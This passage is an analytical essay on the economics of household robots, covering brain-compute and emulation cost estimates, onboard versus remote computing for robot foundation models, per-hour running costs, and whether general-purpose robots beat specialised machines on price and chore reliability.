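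At the high estimate, the robot would need $700,000 worth of computers and use over $100 of electricity a day, and no household would buy it. Someone who favours that estimate can still argue that a human-level mind costs too much to run. But the evidence for the estimate is too weak to support that argument, and a 100-fold fall in hardware prices would be enough to make the computing it calls for cost what the middle estimate's does now.

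The same goes for human-like cognition. The formula counts every synapse in the brain, including those involved in moods, fears and attachments, so these require no computation beyond the 10¹⁵. If makers leave them out of robots, it won't be because of the cost of computing them.

These conversions rely on Carlsmith's assumption that the computer has enough memory and can reach it quickly enough. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and Thor has 0.128 terabytes. Even at the low estimate, the computer would have to fetch 10¹³ weights, or 10 terabytes, per second, while Thor's memory delivers about 0.27 terabytes per second. A program that imitated the brain synapse by synapse would therefore spend most of its time waiting for data. To match the brain's abilities on a robot's own chip, software would have to store information more compactly or reuse each number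 it fetches.

### Emulation at increasing levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, ask how much computing it would take to copy a brain. They distinguish a simulation, which mimics outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. The idea is to scan a brain, record its parts and connections, and have a computer apply the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This could work without anyone understanding how the brain as a whole produces intelligence.

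Brain emulation works only if there is a level of detail below which finer details don't matter. A computer emulator, for example, can ignore the currents inside the original chip because only the ones and zeros affect the result. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level, or where it is. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore listed eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The table shows five of them, with the hardware priced at the same rate as before.

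| Level | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | $7,000 |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | $7 million |
| 6 | Also electrical currents and concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | $70 trillion |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 million | $7 quadrillion |
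| 10 | The behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | $7 × 10³¹ |

These prices exclude memory beyond what comes with each Thor and are based on 8-bit arithmetic, a generous assumption for a chemical simulation. The operation counts are also very rough. Carlsmith points out that the level 4 figure seems inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the table. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second gives 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would raise the price to $70 million.

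Level 3 takes as little computing power as the middle estimate for matching the brain's abilities. If averages over groups of neurons were enough, an emulation might one day fit in a household product. But most of the experts at a 2007 Oxford workshop held by Sandberg and Bostrom's institute thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The poll was informal and covered people already interested in emulation, so it doesn't settle much, but nobody has produced strong evidence that less computing power would be enough.

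The computers would use about 260 kilowatts at level 4 and 2.6 terawatts at level 6, which is most of the electricity the world generates. Running the emulation remotely wouldn't help, because someone would still have to pay for the computers. Emulation at either level is too expensive for a household robot, and at level 6 it will remain so for a long time even if hardware prices keep falling quickly.

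In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, and one second of brain activity took 50 days to simulate. He didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so the program regenerated them as needed. This method works for studying general patterns of activity but not for copying a particular brain, which requires reproducing that brain's own connections.

An emulated brain in a robot would not need a simulated environment, because the robot would sense the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom allow several hundred trillion operations per second for a convincing artificial environment for the emulated person to see, hear and touch. They also warn that new emulations may need time to learn to use an unfamiliar body, so a copied brain might wash dishes badly at first.

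### The cost of mapping a brain

In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues conclude that a lack of data is now the main obstacle to brain emulation, rather than hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's full brain at the level of single neurons. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They think a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a bee, is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for somewhat over $100 million.

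Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a larger brain, the mouse's, with the connections among its 70 million neurons. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to check the software's tracing of each neuron, which would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At the same cost per neuron, imaging a human brain would cost $240 billion to $360 billion, and checking the map would cost $8 trillion to $25 trillion. One map could serve every robot, but even spread over 100 million robots, the checking would add at least $80,000 to the price of each. The imaging would add only about $3,000. The cost of a human map depends mostly on whether software can do the checking, which AI may well make possible.

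However, copying a brain's wiring doesn't reproduce everything the brain does. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a fruit-fly emulation that Eon Systems made public in March 2026. It has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, copied from a real fly's wiring, and it controls a simulated body that walks and grooms its antennae. That is impressive for such a simple model of each neuron, but the connections never change, so the simulated fly can't learn or form memories. A household robot with that limitation couldn't remember where its owners keep the plates.

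Work on the human brain is at a much earlier stage. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists in a project announced in November plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, and questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". The forecast that no consumer robot will run on a human brain emulation by the end of 2036 therefore looks very likely to be correct, even leaving aside the price of the computers.

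### Why speed does not supply the software

The fly also shows that computing power alone isn't enough to simulate a brain. Updating all of its 50 million synapses every millisecond takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of what Thor can do. But to make the fly learn, its makers would need to know the rules by which a fly's synapses change. The roundworm *C. elegans* is an even starker example. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020, Carlsmith reported that no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

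Software that matches the brain's abilities without copying it doesn't need a map of the brain, but if it is built like current AI, it does need training. In training, a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on examples. This takes far more computing than running the finished model. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

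A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that adds up to 10²⁴ operations, and two Thors would also need 30 years to perform them. A developer with a data centre could perform them much faster, but that would help only if the developer also had a learning method as good as the brain's and suitable material for the system to learn from.

Carlsmith's estimates therefore don't show when a robot will have a person's abilities. They only suggest that the chip may not be the obstacle. The developer can spread the cost of training over every robot, as with Drexler's self-driving cars. Developers already spread the cost of general AI models this way. They built these models without copying a brain, and some of the models can control robot arms.

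## What it costs to run a large model on a robot

A developer pays once to train a general model, but someone has to pay for computing time and energy every time the robot moves, and for a network connection if the model runs on a computer somewhere else. If these running costs are high, makers have a strong reason to leave surplus ability out of consumer robots. If they are low, the premise that surplus ability costs money may be true but make little difference to what makers build.

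### From a camera frame to a moving hand

Suppose a robot is reaching for a sock on the floor. In the robot foundation model that the company Physical Intelligence described in *π0.7* (2026), cameras on the robot's body and wrists first take pictures, and software resizes each one to 448 × 448 pixels. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, combines the pictures with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network then computes the next 50 steps of movement, called an *action chunk*. Most of the company's test robots take 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second. Finally, a simple controller turns each step into motor commands.

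The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk based on more recent pictures. The model computes the new chunk while the robot is still moving, so the robot has to stop only if it finishes the old chunk before the new one is ready. Delays too short to stop the robot matter too, because it is reaching for where the sock was when the cameras took the picture. Physical Intelligence simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to prepare the model for them.

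Two slower programs handle the planning. One names the current step of the task, such as "pick up the sock". The other generates an image of how the scene should look soon, and makes a new one whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The faster part of the model uses the latest available plan, so a one-second delay rarely does harm. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoids, also has a separate vision-language module.

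*Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how this division affects where each layer can run. The planning layer updates at most a few times a second, so it can run in a data centre. The action layer sends commands hundreds of times a second. At 200 a second, commands are five milliseconds apart, and a message can take longer than that just to cross a busy Wi-Fi network. The action layer therefore has to run on the robot and be small enough to keep up.

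Action chunks make the division less strict. A remote model that sends a second of movement at once doesn't have to respond within five milliseconds, and Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a data-centre chip. But the controller that keeps the motors on course has to stay on the robot, and so do the reflexes that stop an arm when it hits something. The Chinese technology site 智东西 makes the same point about motion control and safety in *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026).

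### Slower chips, dropped tape and flat batteries

In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) compared the same robot software running on different computers. They used a $25,000 Stretch 3 with wheels and a gripper, a $2,000 TurtleBot 4 with wheels but no arm, and a pair of SO-101 arms at about $300 each. The software ran on three Nvidia boards made for robots, two computers of a kind that could be kept in a building, and an A100 chip in a data centre. The team repeated each task 20 times.

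Memory was the first problem. A program that maps nearby obstacles needed about 2 gigabytes. All the programs for mapping, planning, moving around and handling objects together needed at least 50 gigabytes, too much for the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano or the 32-gigabyte Orin AGX. Loading each program only when the robot needed it would have added many seconds of waiting. Nvidia's world-action model DreamZero needed more than 120 gigabytes by itself.

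Speed was the next constraint. In one task, the SO-101 arms, running an earlier Physical Intelligence model called π0.5, had to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds.

| Computer | Location | Time to compute a chunk | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin AGX | On the robot | 440 ms | 30% |
| Thor | On the robot | 144 ms | 80% |
| A100 | Data centre | 60 ms | 80% |

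The model was the same in all three cases. On the Orin, the arms finished one chunk of movements before the next was ready, so they moved in jerks and dropped the tape or failed to grab it. A robot can therefore fail at a task its model can do. With 20 attempts per chip, a difference of 16 successes to 6 is unlikely to be chance.

Slow chips are less of a problem for planning than for avoiding obstacles. When the team asked the Stretch whether someone had left the laboratory door open, it took 312 seconds on average to find out with the A100, 360 with Thor and 511 with the Orin. A home robot's owner would find the wait annoying, but the robot would still get the answer. The TurtleBot avoided a hidden obstacle every time with the larger boards, but only 70% of the time with the Orin Nano, which sometimes took up to half a second to update the robot's map.

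Running everything on the robot also drains the battery faster. The Stretch's battery holds 216 watt-hours, and its motors and sensors use about 30 watts. With a 6-watt computer that only sends data elsewhere, the battery would last six hours. Pohland and colleagues estimate that a large onboard chip can drain it up to 160% faster, which would cut the six hours to about 2.3.

Remote computing avoids this drain but depends on the network. In the tape task, the robot arms succeeded 80% of the time with a computer in the same building. When the team added an irregular delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way, success fell to 70%. Replacing the computer with the faster A100 raised success back to 80%. If this test also had 20 attempts per setting, the drop was only two attempts, which is weak evidence on its own. Obstacle avoidance fell from 100% to 80% with a similar delay, which makes a real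 effect more likely.

Remote computing can still be faster. The A100 computed a chunk 84 milliseconds faster than Thor, so a robot connected to it would get its next movements sooner if the network's round trip took less than 84 milliseconds. But the network delay varies. On the team's Wi-Fi network, the average round trip rose to nearly 25 milliseconds as more robots sent video, and some messages took far longer.

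Sending video also takes a lot of bandwidth. Three cameras sending uncompressed-quality pictures used about 100 megabits per second, more than many home connections can upload. Compression cut this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second, but the arms then failed more often. Mapping also suffered when each picture had a quarter of the pixels, and the robot's map contained only 85% of the objects it had identified before. In the worst cases, compression reduced accuracy by nearly 20%.

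### How large robot models are

Engineers usually measure a model's size by its number of *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest language models have trillions. According to Chiam and colleagues, most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion, because makers first work out what hardware they can afford and the robot can carry, then design a model to fit it.

π0.7 is at the lower end, with 5 billion parameters, and runs off the robot on a single H100 data-centre chip. DreamZero, with 14 billion, needs two of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to keep up with a moving robot. When the robot maker Telexistence tried DreamZero for its shop robots, it had to run the model in the cloud, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Figure made the opposite choice and runs its Helix model entirely on board.

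Larger models have started to appear. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) has 19 billion parameters and handles text, images, video and robot actions. A start-up has released a robot model with 50 billion parameters (Koetsier, *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, 2026), and Amazon's FAR-1 has 62 billion (Le Monde Informatique, *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique*, 2026).

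FAR-1 is mainly a perception model, on which developers can build systems for moving around and handling objects. It recognises objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. It uses only some of its parameters for each calculation, and Amazon says it can give a short answer about a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds. That is fast enough for planning but not for individual motor commands. FAR-1 might not fit in Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory. Its parameters would fill less than half of that at one byte each, but running a model can take much more memory than storing its parameters. DreamZero has less than a quarter as many parameters and still used over 120 gigabytes in Pohland and colleagues' tests.

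Amazon wants FAR-1 to replace several separate perception programs, which could simplify a robot's software and reduce its computing costs. If that works, a larger and more general model would be cheaper for a maker whose robot would otherwise need all those programs.

Chiam and colleagues still expect generality to cost more overall. A robot that repeats one job needs little planning, so its whole model can be small enough to run on board. A robot for open-ended tasks needs a large planning model, which they expect makers to put in a data centre. This supports the premise that surplus ability costs money, but it also means that a maker can offer a large model's abilities without putting the model in the robot's body.

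### The power gap

DreamZero needs Blackwell data-centre chips, which each use 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and require liquid cooling. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours and that the robot normally uses a few hundred watts, including its onboard computer. At 400 watts, the battery lasts five hours. If the robot also had to power a 1.3-kilowatt chip, the battery would last about 70 minutes. With the two chips that DreamZero uses, it would last about 40 minutes.

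Chiam and colleagues say that one such chip would drain the battery "in minutes", which seems too pessimistic given their own figures. Still, few buyers would want a robot that spends most of its day charging, and the robot would also need a cooling system. Humanoids therefore carry a computer like Thor, which uses 40 to 130 watts. A robot that sends its heavier computing elsewhere needs only 20 to 30 watts for a small computer and a wireless connection.

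Thor is much too slow for DreamZero, although its advertised speed is about twice Carlsmith's middle estimate for the human brain. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, it took 19 seconds to compute a chunk that lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot would stand still more than 90% of the time. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined DreamZero and two VLAs and concluded that smooth, responsive humanoids need substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide.

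### The cost of a robot-hour

A company can share one data-centre chip among several robots because each robot is moving while the chip computes for the others. Chiam and colleagues tested this with DreamZero on a B300, a recent Blackwell chip. Each robot requests new movements every 1.6 seconds and stalls if they don't arrive before the old ones run out. They found that the chip could handle at most seven robots, and with seven, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot stalled.

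Rental prices for these chips vary by provider and contract length. If a B300 rents for a round $7 an hour, the cost per robot-hour is $7 ÷ 7, or $1. At $3.50 an hour, it would be 50 cents.

An onboard chip's cost per hour depends on how many hours the robot works. The table below assumes that Thor costs $3,499, lasts five years and uses 130 watts, with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

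| Robot's work per day | Onboard Thor, per hour | Share of a $7 B300, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.94 | $1.00 |
| 3 hours | $0.66 | $1.00 |
| 8 hours | $0.26 | $1.00 |

Sharing a B300 is cheaper than using an onboard Thor chip only if the robot works less than about two hours a day. But the B300 runs DreamZero, while Thor can only run a smaller model such as π0.5.

The $1 figure depends on generous assumptions. Chiam and colleagues assumed a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, with the chip on the same premises as the robots, which suits a warehouse better than a house. They also sped DreamZero up by removing most of its refinement steps, without the retraining that normally goes with this shortcut, and did not check how well robots would then perform their tasks. The figure also depends on seven robots sharing the chip. If only half of its places are in use on average, the cost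 per robot doubles.

The result also shows only that the robots keep moving, not that they react quickly. A robot that waits 1.16 seconds for its next movements is acting on a picture more than a second old, which may be fine for folding towels but not for avoiding a toddler. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) set a target of about 200 milliseconds for DreamZero. Reserving a whole chip for each robot to meet that target would cost a company $7 per robot-hour.

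NEO rents for $499 a month, so at $19 an hour it would have to save a household 26 hours a month to be worth the rent. If the robot took two hours to save its owner one, it would work 52 hours a month, and the computing would cost $52 with a shared chip or $364 with a reserved one. A company could absorb $52, but $364 would leave little of the rent to pay for the robot itself. Whether a 14-billion-parameter model is affordable for housework therefore depends a lot on how quickly the robot has to react.

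Running smaller models on a shared chip could be cheaper because the chip can process several robots' requests together. Chiam and colleagues say that this makes the output of VLAs rise almost in proportion to the number of requests. Pohland and colleagues measured a smaller benefit for π0.5, with an A100 handling four requests together only 1.6 times as fast as one after another. That was still enough to serve four robots about as quickly as if each had its own Thor. The speedup was 3.6 times for a small vision-language model of the kind used for planning. Planning is therefore cheaper to share, as well as easier to move off the robot.

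### Falling prices

These figures describe 2026, and a common reply to the economic argument is that computing costs fall too quickly for the figures to matter for long. DreamZero, for example, originally took 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk, and Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds. A newer chip by itself made the model only 1.1 times as fast. Nearly all of the 38-fold improvement came from changes such as reusing earlier results, storing numbers with fewer bits and retraining the model to need fewer steps. Because the final version splits the work between two chips, the cost per chunk fell less than the delay did, but it still fell by a factor of about 19 without any drop in chip prices.

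Models of a given size are also becoming more capable. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) has 7 billion parameters, less than half as many as the previous best open model on a robot leaderboard, yet it beat that model and ran up to 3.95 times as fast. In Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters outperforms the company's earlier one with 2.6 billion. The new model's text version fits in about one gigabyte, so even the smallest board in Pohland and colleagues' tests could hold it.

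The price of general ability is falling too. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo, a model that anyone can download, on software tasks drawn from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8, leading closed models of the previous generation. The current Opus 5.5 passed 85%. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5. Part of that saving reflects Ergo's lower ability, but it still did better than the two older models. This trend should make a household robot with a fixed list of chores cheaper to run every year.

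*Distillation* is one way to get a cheaper model with similar behaviour. Developers run a large model on many examples and train a small one to copy its outputs. The small model has less capacity, so developers usually choose examples from the job it will do. They can then pay for general ability once, in the large model, and put a small, specialised model in each robot, which is close to what the economic argument predicts. Amazon's cloud business offers robot developers tools for distillation and for *quantisation*, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits.

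Developers can use similar methods to make a more general model. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models that it had specialised for single tasks. π0.7 roughly matched those specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, so the company no longer needed a separate model for each task.

If computing gets cheaper, makers may spend the savings on larger models instead of making robots cheaper. Xiaomi (2026) found that its robot model's movement errors fell steadily as the model and its training data grew. If that continues, a maker whose computing costs halve has a good reason to double the size of its model. The chips themselves may not get cheaper. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to raise prices for its robot boards once demand grows. The boards also need a lot of memory, which data centres are competing for.

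Even so, today's running costs are a risky basis for a ten-year forecast. If the cost of running a robot for an hour fell from $1 to 10 cents, a maker would save very little by leaving abilities out.

### What cheaper computing would not fix

A cheaper chip doesn't necessarily use less energy. Even if a Blackwell chip cost $100, it would still overheat a humanoid and drain its battery. More efficient chips and smaller models would help, but a robot that works next to people can give off only a limited amount of heat.

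Distance also sets a minimum delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each round trip. Engineers can partly compensate for this. VLASH, a method developed at MIT, uses software alone to cut a robot's reaction delay by up to a factor of 11, according to McLeod (2026), in *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times*. It estimates where the robot will be when its new instructions arrive. This works well for the robot's own arm but helps less with unexpected events, such as a child running into the room.

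Remote computing can also become unavailable. Wi-Fi is weak in some rooms, routers restart, and companies shut down their servers, as happened with Moxie. Chiam and colleagues say that a robot with remote computing still needs simple onboard controls that take over when the connection fails, and a way to reject instructions that arrive too late. Stopping may be enough for a factory robot, but a home robot carrying a pan of boiling water needs to put it down safely first, using only its onboard computer.

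## One general machine or many specialised ones

Besides the cost of running its model, a robot has the costs of developing it and building its body. If one robot can spread those costs over many chores, it may be cheaper than several specialised machines. A maker could then choose general capability to save money, even though no single chore requires it.

### One robot to run every machine

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1953), a detective asks the roboticist Dr Gerrigel why robots have a head and four limbs instead of a shape that suits their work. Gerrigel answers that the reason is economic. A farmer could put an artificial brain in the tractor, reaper, harrow, milker and car, or keep ordinary machines and buy one robot to operate them all, for "a fiftieth or a hundredth the expense". The robot should have a human shape, he says, because people designed cars, chairs, knives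 and forks for human bodies, and copying the body is easier than redesigning the tools.

The saving depends on brains costing far more than anything else, and on the farm having 50 or 100 machines. With the five that Gerrigel names, the saving would be a factor of five. In Asimov's world, designing a new type of brain can take a factory's research staff up to a year. But the chip in a real washing machine costs very little because the machine needs so little intelligence. The point about tools holds up better today, and Rao considers fitting into places built for people one of the better reasons for making humanoids.

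When the detective asks about a robot that could pass for human, Gerrigel thinks one is possible but doubts that it would be profitable. He later agrees that its brain would have to be as much like a human brain as possible. So Gerrigel, who makes the economic case for a general robot, also gives an economic reason not to build one that thinks like a person.

### Moravec's universal robot

Hans Moravec (1991) made a similar case for real machines in *The Universal Robot*. He predicted mass-produced robots that would do in the physical world what personal computers do with data. One robot could clean bathrooms, cook a gourmet meal, weed a lawn or tune up a particular make of car, but each job would need its own complex program. The first of these robots would have "the personality of a washing machine", because their bodies would be general but their software would be narrow.

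Geordie Rose, a co-founder of the robot maker Sanctuary AI, compares general-purpose robots with computers in the company's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*. Early general processors were worse at any one calculation than a purpose-built machine, but they won because people wanted computers that could do many things. For example, Rose's father bought a home computer for spreadsheets, and Rose, then 12, wanted it for a game. Rose adds that the comparison has a limit, because a robot has to cope with whatever it finds, while a processor works in an orderly, unchanging world.

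Rose concludes that a general-purpose robot needs human-like intelligence. But he defines such a robot as one that can do any job in the economy, including an aerospace engineer's and a zoologist's, which is much more than a household needs.

Moravec gave dates for four generations of universal robots.

| Dates | What Moravec expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Mass-produced robots that run a separate program for each job | Missed: households got robot vacuums |
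| 2010–2020 | Robots that learn from signals of success and failure, like a small mammal | Missed as a household product |
| 2020–2030 | Robots that simulate a task before doing it | Partly met: world-action models do something similar, but home robots still do few chores |
| 2030–2040 | Robots that also reason like people | Not yet due, but general models already plan chores |

The first generation of universal robots is at least 16 years late, and computing power isn't the reason. Moravec thought a billion operations per second would be enough, and ordinary desktop computers reached that speed around 2000. Nvidia's Thor is about 500,000 times as fast, yet households still can't buy a universal robot.

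Moravec also put reasoning last, although he knew it was easier for machines than seeing and moving. By 1965 programs could solve calculus problems, while the robots of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Today a general model can still plan chores that a robot's hands can't reliably carry out. Moravec's best prediction was the third generation, though he expected a large community of researchers to build the simulators, and today's models instead learn to predict a scene from recordings.

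### When the general robot becomes cheaper

Suppose a household wants *n* chores done. If it buys a specialised machine for each one, the total cost is

sum over the *n* chores of (*Dᵢ* / *Nᵢ* + *Hᵢ*),

where *Dᵢ* is the cost of developing the machine for chore *i*, *Nᵢ* is the number sold and *Hᵢ* is the cost of its hardware. One general robot costs

*D* / *N* + *H*,

with a much larger development cost *D* and dearer hardware *H*, but the household pays for each only once.

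In an invented example, each type of specialised machine does one chore, costs $50 million to develop, sells 500,000 units and contains $700 of hardware. Each chore then costs the household $800, of which $100 covers development and $700 covers hardware.

Figure's spending gives a rough idea of *D* for the general robot. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (华尔街见闻) reports that the company has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training its Helix model. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that it is also spending a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Suppose this $4.5 billion is the whole development cost, a million households buy the robot, and its hardware costs $8,000, roughly the price of Weave's Isaac 1. Each robot then costs $4,500 + $8,000 = $12,500. Dividing by $800 gives 15.6, so the general robot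 is cheaper for a household that wants at least 16 chores done.

The answer depends on these assumptions. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau Robotics spends $50,000 making each cleaning robot. Data could also cost far more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson says that each step toward generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

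| Change to the example | Cost of a general robot | Chores needed to make it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $12,500 | 16 |
| 10 million robots sold | $8,450 | 11 |
| 100,000 robots sold | $53,000 | 67 |
| Hardware costs $50,000 | $54,500 | 69 |
| Data cost ten times as much | $21,500 | 27 |

Sales matter so much that a company may need factory customers to make a household robot affordable, since they can share the development cost.

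The formula also applies to Moravec's design, a general body with a separate program for each chore. If each program adds $100 to the price, the robot costs $8,000 plus $100 per chore. It is cheaper than specialised machines from 12 chores, but training one model for everything becomes cheaper than separate programs only from 46. Between those points, the cheapest choice is a robot with versatile hands and a fixed set of skills. The economic case for a general body is therefore stronger than the case for a general mind, at least if programs cost this little. They may cost more, because each has to work in every buyer's home. At $500 per program, the single model is cheaper than separate programs from ten chores.

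A chore should count towards the total only if the general robot does it about as well as the machine it would replace. A dishwasher sprays dozens of dishes with very hot water at once. A robot at the sink would wash them one by one, take longer, and probably break some. The household will keep its dishwasher, so washing dishes doesn't help justify the robot. The same is true of washing clothes, and perhaps of vacuuming. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the reliability of machines like robot vacuums to their fixed task.

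However, somebody still has to load the dishwasher. A general robot could do that and then move the laundry to the dryer, using existing machines just as Gerrigel's robot drives the tractor. The specialised alternative is a dishwasher that loads itself, which would be much harder to build than an ordinary one. A specialised machine is therefore better for washing the dishes, but a general robot is still better for loading and unloading them.

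### Rare chores and fixed lists

Specialised machines have another disadvantage when a chore is rare. If only 5,000 households would buy a machine for it, the $50 million development cost comes to $10,000 per household, before the cost of hardware. Nobody will make that machine, so people will still have to do the chore themselves.

Homes contain a lot of such work. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulated test for household robots, includes 365 everyday tasks in the kitchen alone, spread over 2,500 different kitchens. Suppose a home has 365 chores and that their frequency falls in proportion to their rank, so that the tenth most common chore comes up a tenth as often as the most common one. The share of requests that a robot can meet with the *k* most common chores is then

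(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/365).

If the robot can do 10 chores, it can meet 45% of requests. With 20 chores it can meet 56%, and with 100 it can meet 80%. Each added chore covers fewer requests than the last, so the robot needs 191 chores to reach 90%. A maker that adds chores one by one would spend most of its effort on chores that owners seldom ask for, and owners would still often ask for something the robot can't do.

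This model is only an illustration, and a steeper fall in frequency changes the conclusion. If the tenth chore comes up a hundredth as often as the first, ten chores cover 94% of requests and a fixed list works very well. Makers would need records of what households ask for to know which curve is closer to real demand. The model also counts requests rather than hours. Finding a lost earring is rare but might take an afternoon, while most rare jobs take a few minutes, so having a robot do them would save little time.

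### Twenty steps without a mistake

A robot that can attempt many chores is useful only if it can finish them. Clearing a table might take 20 steps, such as picking up a plate, scraping it and putting it in the rack. If the robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the chore with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps |
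|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To finish nine times out of ten, the robot needs 99.5% at every step.

Tests show the same pattern. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports results for a world-action model on 50 of the RoboCasa365 tasks. The model succeeded at single kitchen actions, such as closing the fridge, 78% of the time on average. Among longer tasks, it loaded the dishwasher in 54% of attempts, prepared coffee in 22% and packed identical lunches in 6%. It did well on some longer tasks, though, such as scrubbing a cutting board, where it succeeded 90% of the time.

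Planning has the same problem, even before the robot handles any objects. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) tested household planning in simulation, and the best models reached 59% of the individual goals but completed only 16% of the full tasks. Those models included GPT-5, so current ones would probably do better. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan et al., 2026) found a smaller gap. The best planner completed 72% of the work on average and finished 45% of the tasks.

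Robots can carry out long sequences of actions. In a four-minute demonstration described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help. The task took 61 separate actions, according to Ngo (2026) in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. To complete a run like that half the time, a robot would need to succeed at 98.9% of its actions. But a single successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails.

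Assuming that steps fail independently is too pessimistic if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. With one retry at each step, a 95% success rate becomes 99.75%, and the robot finishes 95% of 20-step chores instead of 36%. A robot can retry after dropping a sock, but not after breaking a glass or burning onions. Recovery also requires some general capability, because there are many more ways for a chore to fail than to succeed. Specialised machines often avoid the problem because their tasks have fewer steps or repeat the same steps under the same conditions.

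### Six household chores in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on six household chores for Epoch AI, using five categories. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills, but with severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable under controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means limited real-world use, and "production deployment" means proven commercial use.

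No household chore reached either kind of deployment. Laundry and bedroom tidying did best. One company's robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed the quality check, but the towels were simple and uniform. In the kitchen, no robot could deal with the dishes, put things away and wipe the surfaces. No robot had closed a trash bag or taken one out of an indoor bin. A humanoid watered plants but also poured water on the leaves and the floor. Cooking came last because no general robot had made pasta or a salad, or learned new recipes from a few examples.

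Rivière and Denain identified transfer as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations used robots trained for a particular task in a particular setting, and only laundry and tidying had good evidence of success in unfamiliar homes. They found that robots take two to ten times as long as people, but considered speed less important because nobody has to watch the robot work. However, a general robot does its chores one after another, while specialised machines can all run at once. If a general robot took six times as long as a person, 28 hours of weekly chores would fill all 168 hours of its week, leaving no time to charge.

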